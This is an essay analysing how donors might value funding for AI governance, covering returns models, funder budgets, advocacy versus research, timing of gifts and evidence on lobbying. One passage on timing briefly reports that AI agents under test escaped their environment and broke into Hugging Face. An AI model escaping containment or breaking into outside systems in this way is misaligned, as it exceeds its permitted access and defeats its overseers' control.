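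But Kwa says his range doesn't apply to problems that may be impossible, that nobody has a plan for attacking, or whose returns are far from logarithmic. Teleportation would be extremely useful, for example, but nobody works on it because nobody knows where to begin. Sceptics about AI governance usually claim one of these exceptions. They may think that competing states will never restrain AI development, however much is spent on advocacy, or that nobody knows which rules would make powerful AI safe. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt is at least a plan, but a sceptic can accept that it would work if states adopted it and still put the chance of their doing so at well under 1%. The thousandfold comparison also suits advocacy less well than mathematics, because legislators have limited time to listen to anyone. Kwa's argument gives pessimists a reason to specify which exception they are claiming,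 but it can't show that they are wrong to claim it.

A lack of existing work can be a sign that an exception applies. The formula divides by existing spending, so a topic with $3 million of spending looks a hundred times as good as one with $300 million, and a topic with none looks infinitely good. In practice, there may be no organisation to fund, or other funders may have looked and found an obstacle. In the model, total spending below the threshold a achieves nothing by itself, and the 1/x rule applies only after a field has passed that point.

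### Objections to multiplying three guesses

Most donors are unsure about all three factors, and multiplying a best guess for each gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) illustrates the error with a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One puzzle pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour. The other is trivial and pays $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying the averages values an hour's attempt at $250. The attempt is actually worth about $1, because the large prize comes with the puzzle that is almost impossible to solve.

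AI governance could easily have this structure. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, AI progress is fast and states are racing each other. The risk is 10%, and doubling governance spending removes 0.1% of it, or one basis point. In the second, progress is slow and regulators can keep up. The risk is 0.1%, and a doubling removes 4% of it, or 0.4 of a basis point. The average risk is about 5% and the average tractability is about 2%, the same as in the table's more hopeful column. Multiplying these averages gives about ten basis points per doubling, but the expected value is only 0.7. At $300 million of existing spending, a basis point therefore costs nearly $300 million, rather than the $20 million the averages imply. Tractability might instead be higher when the risk is higher, since a visible danger could frighten legislators into acting, and then the averages would understate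 the value of the work. In either case, the donor should multiply risk by tractability within each situation and then average the results.

Neglectedness can also be counted more than once. A problem may look tractable because nobody has tried the easy approaches, and it may still be large for the same reason. A donor who scores AI governance highly on tractability because "there is so much low-hanging fruit", and then highly on neglectedness because few people work on it, has counted one fact twice. Donors can avoid this by comparing the problem with others that receive equally little money when they judge its tractability. Asking what doubling the field's funding would achieve does part of this automatically, because the amount of money in a doubling depends on how much the field already has.

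Some critics would rather drop the exercise and, wherever possible, directly estimate the good done by the next dollar. This avoids having to measure the whole problem or assume that returns diminish. A related proposal replaces the three factors with importance, tractability and crowdedness, where crowdedness is the amount people already spend. Tractability then means the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves, which depends on crowdedness. To estimate it, a donor plots the share of the problem solved against total spending and finds the slope at the current level of spending. A crowded field can be a better use of money than an empty one if its curve is steeper, which a donor who treats neglectedness as a virtue in itself may overlook.

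Estimating each factor separately is reasonable for comparing whole fields, where the donor has little else to go on, because the factors can be easier to judge than the total. Few people could say how much AI risk $1,000 would remove, but they might have a view on what the field would achieve with twice as many people. A figure for each factor also lets others see where they disagree. The case for this method is much weaker for a particular grant. If the grant would pay for a campaign for one bill, the donor can estimate how much the money would raise the bill's chances and how much the law would lower the risk, without needing a figure for what the whole world spends on AI governance.

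### When returns don't diminish

Dividing by existing spending can mislead if returns are constant. Suppose removing the whole 5% risk would take $10 billion, and every million dollars makes the same progress. Each basis point of risk reduction then costs $20 million, however much has already been spent. Doubling spending from $300 million solves 3% of the problem and doubling it from $1 billion solves 10%, so tractability appears to more than triple, although an extra dollar achieves the same amount in both cases. Neglectedness falls to match, so the product is still correct, but a donor can't learn anything useful from either factor alone. A donor who looked only at neglectedness would wrongly prefer the field when it was smaller.

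MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a version that avoids this:

progress per extra dollar = (full solution ÷ total cost of the full solution) × leverage

The first term, the average progress per dollar over the whole job, serves here as the measure of tractability. Leverage is the progress made by the next dollar divided by that average. In the example, it is 1 regardless of existing spending. Leverage is above 1 if the field still has unusually easy gains to make and below 1 if it has used them up. With increasing returns, leverage can rise as more people join, so high leverage doesn't imply that a problem is neglected.

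The drawback is that the donor has to know what the full solution would cost. Cotton-Barratt built his model for cases where nobody knows this even roughly. MacAskill and colleagues allow a relevant benchmark to replace the full solution, which makes their version practical for smaller goals. For example, a fellowship programme that aims to place 50 AI specialists in government can estimate the total cost. If every placement costs the same and does the same amount of good, leverage is 1 and the donor can ignore how many placements others have funded.

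### Votes, coalitions and deadlines

The logarithmic model can apply to a bill that a legislature either passes or rejects, because it already assumes an all-or-nothing problem. Its curve is smooth only because the donor doesn't know how much work success requires. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives policy change as an example of an all-or-nothing problem, and warns against replacing this uncertainty with a best guess.

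Suppose other donors are about to spend $10 million on a campaign to pass a law, and a new donor who thinks it needs $12 million considers adding the last $2 million. If the $12 million figure were certain, the new donor's money would raise the chance of success from zero to 100%. If the campaign could need anywhere from $5 million to $20 million, with every doubling equally likely, the extra $2 million raises the chance by 13 percentage points. If the range is $1 million to $100 million, it raises the chance by four. Appeals such as "we are nearly there and your gift will make the difference" are therefore usually exaggerated, though four percentage points may still be well worth $2 million if the law is good.

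The smooth curve no longer fits when somebody knows more about the threshold. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with an unpredictable part and a predictable part that can't be avoided. Campaigns for ballot measures in American states are an example, because organisers must collect a legal minimum of signatures before anyone can vote. Half the required signatures are worth nothing, and experienced organisers can estimate what the full number will cost. Spending less than that gives the campaign no chance of success unless someone is going to supply the rest.

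Coalitions have a similar but more gradual effect. A single advocate may be unable to follow every committee, while ten can divide the work, and legislators may ignore a group until enough businesses, unions or churches have joined it. Each new member adds more influence than the last until the coalition is large enough to be taken seriously, and then the gains shrink, so a plot of influence against size is S-shaped.

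Spending can also have almost no effect at any level if the majority leader has decided never to hold a vote, or if opponents match every new dollar. Deadlines can make spending ineffective too. Cotton-Barratt's formula measures the value of having a solution a year sooner, but if a legislative session ends in June, a persuasive report in July is worth nothing until the next session, if there is one. Extra money that arrives in May may come too late to hire anyone, so additional funding can stop helping a campaign weeks before the vote.

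The table below shows the chance of winning an invented campaign at different levels of total spending. The logarithmic row assumes the spending needed to win is between $1 million and $100 million. The threshold row assumes everyone knows it is $10 million. The S-shaped row uses the formula x² ÷ (x² + 100), where x is total spending in millions of dollars.

| Total spending | $1m | $2m | $4m | $8m | $16m | $32m |
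|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| S-shaped | 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% | 72% | 91% |
| Flat | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A donor with $1 million should act differently in each row. On the logarithmic curve, the best time to give is just after the campaign has raised its first million, because the next million adds 15 percentage points to its chance of winning. On the S-shaped curve, that million adds only three points, while the same gift to a campaign that already has $4 million adds six, so the neglected campaign is the worse choice. On the threshold curve, the gift is worthless unless the campaign would otherwise end up with between $9 million and $10 million. On the flat curve, the donor should keep the money, because the campaign has a 5% chance of winning with or without it.

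Thresholds and S-curves also make the value of each donor's gift depend on what others give. The first $1 million on the S-shaped curve buys one percentage point if nobody else gives, but in a $10 million campaign each million buys five on average. Ten donors with $1 million each would therefore do much better funding the same campaign than ten different ones. They could promise to give only if the others do, or one large funder could pay for the whole campaign. In either case, the useful figure is the average return on the whole $10 million, because the slope at the first dollar is almost no help in judging whether the campaign is worth running.

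Two features of policy work smooth these curves. Legislators often pass a weaker bill when they reject a strong one, so a campaign that falls short may still achieve something. And a funder who supports many campaigns in many places will see some succeed at low cost and others only at high cost, so returns across the portfolio again follow something like the logarithmic curve. This second effect disappears if most of the benefit depends on one success. Cotton-Barratt excludes that case from his rule for fields, and recommends the model for a single problem when one discovery would be far more valuable than the next. Donors who think that only an international halt would prevent extinction are in that position, even if their grantees help pass many smaller laws.

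### What a funder can observe

Before the result is known, a funder can get some evidence about which curve applies by asking easy questions. For a possible threshold, the funder can find out what the campaign legally needs, how many legislators have publicly committed themselves and what similar campaigns have cost. If experienced people on both sides give similar figures for the threshold, it is probably known. If their figures differ by a factor of ten, the logarithmic model better describes what anybody knows.

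A funder can look for an S-curve by asking applicants for three budgets, at half, one and two times the requested amount, with the results they expect from each. If the half-sized project loses most of its value because it can't afford a lobbyist in the capital or a second state office, returns are probably increasing over that range. If it only drops the least important reports, returns are diminishing. Applicants have a reason to claim that every dollar is essential, so their answers are more credible if they have run on a smaller budget before and can show what changed.

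A flat curve is harder to recognise, because a campaign that isn't working and one that hasn't yet reached its threshold both produce nothing. The best clue is usually the obstacle. If undecided legislators want a clearer text or evidence that the rule is workable, money can pay for those. If they say their party leader has forbidden the vote, money probably can't remove the obstacle. The funder should also check whether earlier increases in spending changed any intermediate result, such as the number of sponsors or the wording of a draft, and whether the grantee can still hire people before the deadline.

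A field's history provides a rough check on the logarithmic rule. If funding grows by a constant percentage each year and returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a steady pace. Cotton-Barratt observes this with new drugs in the United States, where approvals have risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing resources. He also shows how to quantify such a pattern. If medical research spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3% increase in total resources buys about 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy. A funder could try the same calculation with AI governance spending and the number of AI safety provisions that legislatures adopt each year. These provisions would be easy to count, but the count would also rise if AI frightened legislators into acting unprompted, or if advocates settled for provisions that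 developers were already following.

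## What the next dollar would buy, now or later

In the logarithmic model, the value of the next dollar depends on how much the field already spends, so a donor needs that figure to use the model. The examples assumed $300 million or $1 billion. Nobody publishes the real total for AI governance, and most funders' announcements mix governance with technical research.

### Who pays for the work

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the grantmaker's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The grantmaker committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. These totals don't measure governance funding, and the largest grants in the announcement pay for technical research. They include $160 million for Resolution,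 a new organisation working on alignment, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

Coefficient Giving's AI Governance & Policy team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to its job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks). Neither the advertisement nor the announcement makes clear whether the $351 million includes this money. If it does, governance received about 40% of the total. If it doesn't, the two sums add up to about $490 million and governance received a little under 30%. The announcement contains a small hint that the sums overlap. It describes a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and one of the two people who recommended that grant leads the governance team.

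Besides lobbying for laws, the team's $140 million pays for tests of AI models, ways of verifying international agreements, information security and general research on strategy.

The most complete information available on other funders is one compiler's set of estimates from mid-2026. The estimates cover AI safety as a whole, and many are guesses based on public announcements.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
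|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to wealthy donors) | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit owner of a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures (Swiss nonprofit) | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences (foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10m | $20m |
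| Lightcone Commons (new fund with several donors) | $0 | $20m |

The errors could be large. The compiler's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $49 million higher than the one Coefficient Giving announced, perhaps because the two count different grants. The $350 million for Longview is double the amount by which a running total on its website rose in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure includes work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Some money is also counted twice because it passes through two funders. Still, the columns add up to about $535 million and $1.8 billion, so the field's funding has probably about tripled in a year.

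The governance part could be anywhere from about $200 million to more than $600 million in 2026. The low figure assumes that Coefficient Giving's governance grants stayed at $140 million and that a tenth of the other funders' money went to governance. The high figure assumes that Coefficient Giving's governance grants grew as fast as its AI total and that a third of the other funders' money went to governance. Under the logarithmic rule, that range alone changes the price of a basis point threefold.

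The table omits grants from the European AI & Society Fund, whose *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports €13.6 million in awards since 2020 to public interest groups in 27 countries. Those groups mostly want AI companies and governments to answer to the public, so a donor who judges work by how much it reduces extinction risk might count only a little of what they do. The table also leaves out spending on governments' own staff, AI companies' policy departments, and elections, such as Public First's.

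*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 100 non-technical AI safety staff, who work on policy, governance and advocacy, in 2022 and 500 in 2025, though a commenter thought the count missed dozens of organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* offers grantmakers in Washington between $189,000 and $280,000 a year. At that pay, an extra $1 million would employ four or five people for a year before overheads, adding roughly 1% to the 2025 headcount.

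### What is in short supply

The million adds four or five people only if suitable people want the jobs and have something useful to do. The binding constraint is whatever currently holds the work back, and adding more of anything else changes little. It may be money, skilled people, grantmakers' time, access to officials or the legal form of the money.

Coefficient Giving said in its announcement that staff time, specifically grantmakers' time, is the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact. Each grantmaker in its catastrophic risk division handles more than $10 million a year on average, and some handle over $50 million in their first year. When it closed its request for AI governance proposals, it said it wanted staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves. If a grantmaker who costs $280,000 moves $10 million that would otherwise have gone unspent, each dollar of salary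 releases about $36 of grants.

A donor can't get that return by giving money to Coefficient Giving, which can already afford the salaries but can't find enough people to hire. But a donor with time and relevant knowledge can do some of the missing investigation. Someone who spent a career in a state legislature might judge a $150,000 proposal for work in that state better than a busy grantmaker in Washington.

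These descriptions come partly from recruitment pages, which have a reason to stress the shortage of staff. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also says that funding falls well short of the opportunities across its focus areas. Staff and money can both be short if many projects look good on paper but each needs weeks of somebody's attention before it can use a grant. Coefficient Giving has since eased the staffing constraint. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the quicker decisions are worse.

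Money can relieve a shortage of skilled people, but slowly. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. Higher nonprofit salaries would attract a few of them, but would also lead nonprofits to bid against one another for people already in the field, so each dollar would buy less work. Training adds skilled people, but it takes time. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. It admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This record is encouraging, although the programme did the count itself and many of those alumni might have entered the field anyway.

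Access to officials is harder to buy. The head of one Washington advocacy group guessed in 2025 that the average congressional staffer could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. Staffers surely give it more time now, but if their attention is the constraint, a new group seeking the same meetings mostly takes time from existing groups. A donor can ask an applicant which offices it met last month and whether any followed up.

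Under US tax law, an organisation's legal form affects how much political work it can do and who can fund it. Section 501(c)(3) charities can receive tax-deductible gifts, but they may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. Section 501(c)(4) groups may lobby as much as they like, but gifts to them aren't deductible, and many foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes can't give to them or choose not to. A project can therefore be short of money it can legally use even when charitable money is plentiful.

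If a tax deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, an individual donor can put $1 million into a charity for $650,000 out of pocket, while the same $650,000 puts only $650,000 into a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. The lobbying group is the better gift if it does more than about one and a half times as much good with each dollar. It may easily do so if it has been turning away useful work because nearly all its potential funders can pay only for research.

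The applicant's recent history is usually a better guide than its budget to what is holding it back. An organisation is short of money if it has a good candidate ready to start and can't fund the salary, but not if it has 18 months of reserves and two senior posts that have been empty since last winter.

### Whose money the gift replaces

Even an organisation that needs money may not need this donor's money, since a gift that displaces another funder's grant in effect pays for whatever that funder does instead. To put a number on this replaceability, let r be the chance that another funder would have paid:

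value of the gift = (1 − r) × value of the project + r × value of the other funder's next-best grant

A weaker project can be the better use of a donor's money if it is less likely to be funded otherwise. In an example with invented figures, two projects each need $1 million. The first would remove 0.1 of a basis point of existential risk and is so obviously good that it has an 80% chance of getting the money from the large funder anyway. The second would remove only 0.05 of a basis point, but it is obscure and has a 10% chance. If the large funder would have paid, the donor's gift frees $1 million for its next-best grant, which would remove 0.02 of a basis point. A gift to the first project therefore removes an expected 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036 of a basis point, at a cost of about $28 million per basis point. A gift to the second removes an expected 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.047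 of a basis point, at about $21 million per basis point.

The difference grows if the large funder is short of staff time. The million that the donor saves the funder may go unspent for a year or two because nobody has time to investigate another project. If the saved money has no effect in the relevant period, the gift to the first project is worth only 0.02 of a basis point. A donor may do better to save the large funder's time, for example by investigating a project thoroughly and sharing the results.

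Small donors are therefore useful mainly for funding what large funders can't or won't. Large funders turn down some projects because they are too small. In its request for proposals, Coefficient Giving said it would ideally leave projects under $200,000 a year to other funders, though applicants rejected elsewhere could still apply. Large funders also turn down political work, for the tax reasons above. Some organisations also want donors with no stake in what they examine. Part of the new philanthropy will come from people whose wealth is in AI companies, and a group that audits those companies may find it easier to defend its findings if it also has other donors.

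Disagreement among funders also leaves gaps, but fewer than a donor might think after talking to only one funder. Coefficient Giving passes proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists. Jaan Tallinn, who supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, wants to support restrictions on AI such as speed limits and off-switches, so a campaign that another funder finds too radical may appeal to him.

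A rejected project may also be a bad one. If four experienced grantmakers have turned it down, another funder is unlikely to support it, but the donor should also expect less from it. The donor should ask them why they declined. "It's below our minimum size" and "we can't give to a lobbying group" leave the project's quality open, but "the director can't keep staff" is evidence against the project.

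Another kind of opportunity is to help create new projects. Coefficient Giving's letter says that many of its best grants were far above its funding bar and existed only because its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves. Once such a project exists, plenty of funders will pay for it, so the last donor adds little and most of the counterfactual impact belongs to whoever made it fundable, often for a small sum.

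### Research or advocacy

The sharpest public dispute about what large funders neglect began when the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed after running out of money in 2025. CAIP had spent about two years asking the US Congress for strong laws against catastrophic AI risk, including licences for the most advanced systems. After the closure, its executive director published a series of essays arguing that AI safety funders had paid for far too much research and far too little advocacy.

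He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers in US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He based the counts on job titles from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and left out his own ten employees because they were about to lose their jobs. He didn't publish the underlying list, so readers can't easily check how he classified people. Many researchers also brief officials, so he assumed that each spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional, which brings the ratio down to nearly three to one.

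The argument from the ratio is that researchers help mainly by making advocates more persuasive, so each researcher is worth less when there are few advocates. He compared this to a building crew, which can use a surveyor if it has a thousand people but should have everyone hammering if it has only two.

On his count, one more advocate increases advocacy by 1.8% and one more researcher increases research by 0.5%. If a 1% increase in either is equally useful, adding an advocate is as useful as adding 3.6 researchers. Assuming the two cost the same to employ, the existing ratio of researchers to advocates is right only if 1% more research is worth 3.6 times as much as 1% more advocacy. That could be true. A meeting with a staffer serves one office, while a method for verifying a treaty may serve several governments and company staff, and it remains available after the staffer changes jobs.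 But someone who defends the ratio should be able to explain why research is that much more useful.

His best evidence is a list of eleven proposals that researchers had published but that, as far as he knew, nobody had turned into a finished policy. One was a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits with the public, which dated from 2020 and still lacked sample wording for a company's charter. Another would require AI developers to carry insurance, but nobody had settled how much. These cases show that ideas don't become law by themselves, but not all of them show a shortage of lobbyists. Working out insurance limits, or what it would cost to add a location tracker to a chip, is practical research. Much of the list still needs someone who can draft a bill and answer technical questions about it.

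Funding estimates agree with the headcount. A former CAIP employee put direct advocacy at less than 3% of AI safety funding in 2025, or around $20 million a year, but gave a range of 1–15% because funders often don't publish political grants. The director also counted people at five major AI safety funders and, by his weighting, found the equivalent of 19 with a background in research and five with one in political advocacy. He inferred that the funders favoured research because they were comfortable with it. That is possible, but funders with good reasons to concentrate on research would also have hired researchers.

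Funders mostly didn't explain their decisions in public, so this account of their reasons is largely second-hand. The former employee found that few funders opposed advocacy altogether. They set a high bar for it because a clumsy group can use up officials' patience, make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that lasts, whereas a weak research paper usually goes unread. Several people familiar with the funding decisions also blamed CAIP's trouble mainly on CAIP itself. It had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and two of its founding team had left early. The employee had at first blamed the funders more, but gave CAIP's mistakes more weight after hearing this.

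CAIP's record is inconclusive. Its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional staffers and got three offices to accept changes to draft bills, but the former employee said nobody really knows whether any of this had an impact. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP more than once, so CAIP didn't close because funders uniformly refused to fund advocacy. Both of its defenders had just lost their jobs there, so they weren't neutral judges of whether it deserved more money, but they knew the work well and shouldn't be dismissed.

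The funders have since moved towards the critics' position. Coefficient Giving hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June. Coefficient Giving has now set up a separate US AI policy team under Caleb Watney. The team has advertised for people who can help build bipartisan coalitions that survive a change of government, and it expects each grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. One grantmaker could allocate more than the $20 million that the former CAIP employee thought went to direct advocacy in 2025.

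This makes the 2025 ratio a poor guide for a donor in late 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the count, and job advertisements are evidence of planned grants, not actual ones. The new team was still taking job applications in August, so its money may take months to reach organisations. An advocacy group that needs to hire before the next legislative session could use a bridging grant. A donor who plans to support established advocacy groups for years should expect Coefficient Giving to become a large competitor for the same opportunities.

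### Spending now or saving

A donor who expects a large funder to arrive soon might give before it does, or wait until the rush is over. The general case for waiting is strongest when the problem will last. Philip Trammell, an economist who works on philanthropy, argues that investors earn a return partly because most people are impatient. He concludes that donors who care as much about people in a hundred years as about people today can do more good by investing while others spend. At 7% a year, $1 million grows to about $29 million in fifty years.

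In two years the invested money grows to $1.14 million. If the decisive choices about AI come within a few years, a donor who waits has almost no time to earn returns. Coefficient Giving says that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive that soon. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, who was once sceptical of the organisation's AI work, writes that people with shorter forecasts have been more accurate than he was. Both remain uncertain, and Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if the technology takes much longer. A donor who is confident that it will take decades has more reason to accept Trammell's argument for waiting.

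The philosopher Toby Ord analysed the timing of labour rather than money. People who work on a danger long before it arrives know less about it than those who work close to it, so they may solve the wrong problem. But work that changes a field's direction, builds skills or brings in more people benefits from starting early, because its effects have time to spread. This suggests that the best timing for a governance grant depends on what it funds. Training policy staff is a good use of the first dollars. Work on detailed rules for systems that nobody has built can often wait, unless a legislature is about to write those rules anyway.

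Legislatures and companies act on their own schedules, so funding can come too late to help. It can miss a legislative deadline or a policy window, which is a limited period in which a change that is usually blocked becomes possible. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a recent case where timing mattered in the same way, though no law was involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant the previous November. Redwood existed before that grant, and OpenAI might well have found someone else, but no donor could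 have built a team with that expertise in the weeks after the break-in.

Policy windows are also a reason to hold some money back. An organisation with skilled staff but no free cash can't suddenly double its travel to a state capital or commission a poll. A donor can pay for the staff now and keep a smaller reserve that they are willing to release within days.

The other large consideration is how much money will arrive from elsewhere. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. TNW traces the figure to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She valued the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, and a 10% annual payout would be $37 billion. Semafor's *Tech IPOs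 set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicts that tens of billions will reach effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar given and is behind much AI safety funding.

No one knows how much of this would go to AI governance. One per cent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, more than two and a half times what Coefficient Giving's governance team directed in 2025. The forecast depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public and keeping their value. TNW points out that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when the need for scrutiny was growing. It is less certain that the need would be growing, since a crash might also slow AI development and give everyone more time. But money from a donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI companies would be more valuable in such a crash, because many other donors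 would have less to give.

Existing donors are giving faster as well. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. In remarks published by Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS, 2026), Tuna says they are approaching a rate of spending that would eventually use up their fortune. Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025.

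Outside AI, more money has already lowered the funding bar, which is how effective a grant must be for a funder to make it. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, GiveWell lowered its bar in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient Giving lowered its own from 2,000 times to 1,000. Compared with giving at the bar a year earlier, a dollar held back and given at the bar now does three-quarters as much good at GiveWell and half as much at Coefficient Giving.

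### If the field's budget triples

An example with invented figures illustrates the same effect in AI governance. Suppose the field spends $300 million a year and the next basis point costs $21 million, as in the logarithmic model's more optimistic case. A donor can give $1 million now, removing about 0.048 of a basis point, or invest it at 7% and give $1.14 million in two years.

If the field's budget triples to $900 million in the meantime, the cost of removing a basis point also triples, to about $62 million. The saved money then removes 0.018 of a basis point, 38% of what it would have removed if spent immediately. To break even, the saved money would also have to triple, which would take a return of 73% a year.

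The result depends on how fast returns diminish. On the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, tripling spending cuts the value of the next dollar by about a third instead of two-thirds. The table shows the good the saved million does as a multiple of the good it would have done now.

| Field's budget in two years | Logarithmic returns | Flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2.29 | 1.48 |
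| Stays the same | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Triples | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Saving is better if the budget stays the same or falls. If the budget will either triple or stay the same, giving now is better when the chance of tripling is above about 19% under logarithmic returns, or about 37% on the flatter curve. Funding forecasts go wrong quickly. In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but a few months later it was on track to nearly triple.

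The most important decisions may be over before the saved money is ready, and a 20% chance of that lowers the 0.38 to about 0.31. But the donor may also learn something by waiting. To make up for a tripled budget under logarithmic returns, the grants they choose in two years would have to be about 2.6 times as good, compared with other grants made then, as the ones they could choose today. A newcomer might manage that by spending the two years finding out who is good at this work, but a professional grantmaker with a list of strong applicants probably couldn't.

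The calculation assumes that the extra money would go to the same set of opportunities. If the new donors also found new organisations to fund, the price would rise by less than threefold, and in work with thresholds it could fall. Coefficient Giving is betting on something like this. It argues that resources received today are worth more than those received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan, and it wants the field to be able to use the coming money well.

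The same tripling that reduces the value of an ordinary grant can therefore increase the value of one that prepares the field. Suppose the donor's $1 million pays for a small team that finds and trains leaders for new policy organisations, and that in two years those organisations receive $20 million from other donors. At $62 million per basis point, the $20 million would ordinarily remove 0.32 of a basis point. If better leaders make it 20% more effective, the donor's grant removes an extra 0.064, a third more than the 0.048 it would have removed through ordinary work today. If they make it only 10% more effective, or if only half the money arrives, the grant removes an extra 0.032, and the donor should have funded the ordinary work.

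## What research shows about money and policy change

Every price quoted so far assumes that money spent on governance work changes policy at some rate, but nobody has measured that rate for AI. Political scientists and economists have tried for decades to measure it for other issues, mostly in the United States, and have usually found that money affects policy less than press coverage implies. This may be partly because its effects are hard to detect.

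### Lobbying

The broadest evidence comes from a study of 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington around 2000, which became the book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Most earlier research had concentrated on prominent fights, so Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, drew organisations at random from the federal lobbying register, weighted towards the most active, and asked each about the last issue it had worked on. They interviewed more than 300 people and identified 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome. They recorded each side's lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, former officials on the payroll and allies in government. UNC Endeavors reports that they followed the issues for four years to see who won.

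The correlation between an individual organisation's resources and its success was always below 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When the team compared the sides on each issue, the richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how they measured wealth. According to the publisher's summary on Chicago Reference, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successes and failures.

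One of the failures was a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. The phone companies had plenty of money, a former White House counsel as a lobbyist, nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opponents. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and the session ended. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, and lawmakers were no longer willing to give up the revenue.

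Leech and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak link between a group's wealth and its success. One is that a serious effort by one side provokes a response from the other. When Congress debated permanent normal trade relations with China, opponents had the help of the House Democratic leadership's vote-counting operation. They lost because supporters had the White House, three former presidents, much of American business and the Republicans in both chambers. The other is that rich and poor groups often end up as allies. The phone companies, for example, recruited consumer groups because they needed a more sympathetic public face. Allies win or lose together, so one group's wealth doesn't predict much about its success.

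The evidence is less conclusive than it looks. At most 65 of the 98 issues had a contest in which the team could compare the sides' resources, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The data therefore rule out the richer side winning 80% of the time, but on some measures of wealth they are compatible with it winning 60%, which would be a large advantage for a donor to buy. The study also looks at attempts to change existing law. An industry that shaped the law decades ago can benefit every year without a new fight, and the comparison does not count that as an effect of its money.

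The study also provides little evidence about groups with no money at all. According to a Cato Institute review, the team did find that money gets groups a place in Washington policymaking, and that the issues of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda. A donor who funds the first competent advocate on a neglected AI question is paying for that place. Adding to an established group's budget is much closer to what the study measured.

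Advocates sometimes hope to win by changing how legislators think about an issue. According to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), only four of the 98 issues studied were reframed, which should make donors cautious about paying for a new "narrative" through a two- or three-year grant. Politics has also changed since the study's interviews. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same issues to examine whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizens' groups.

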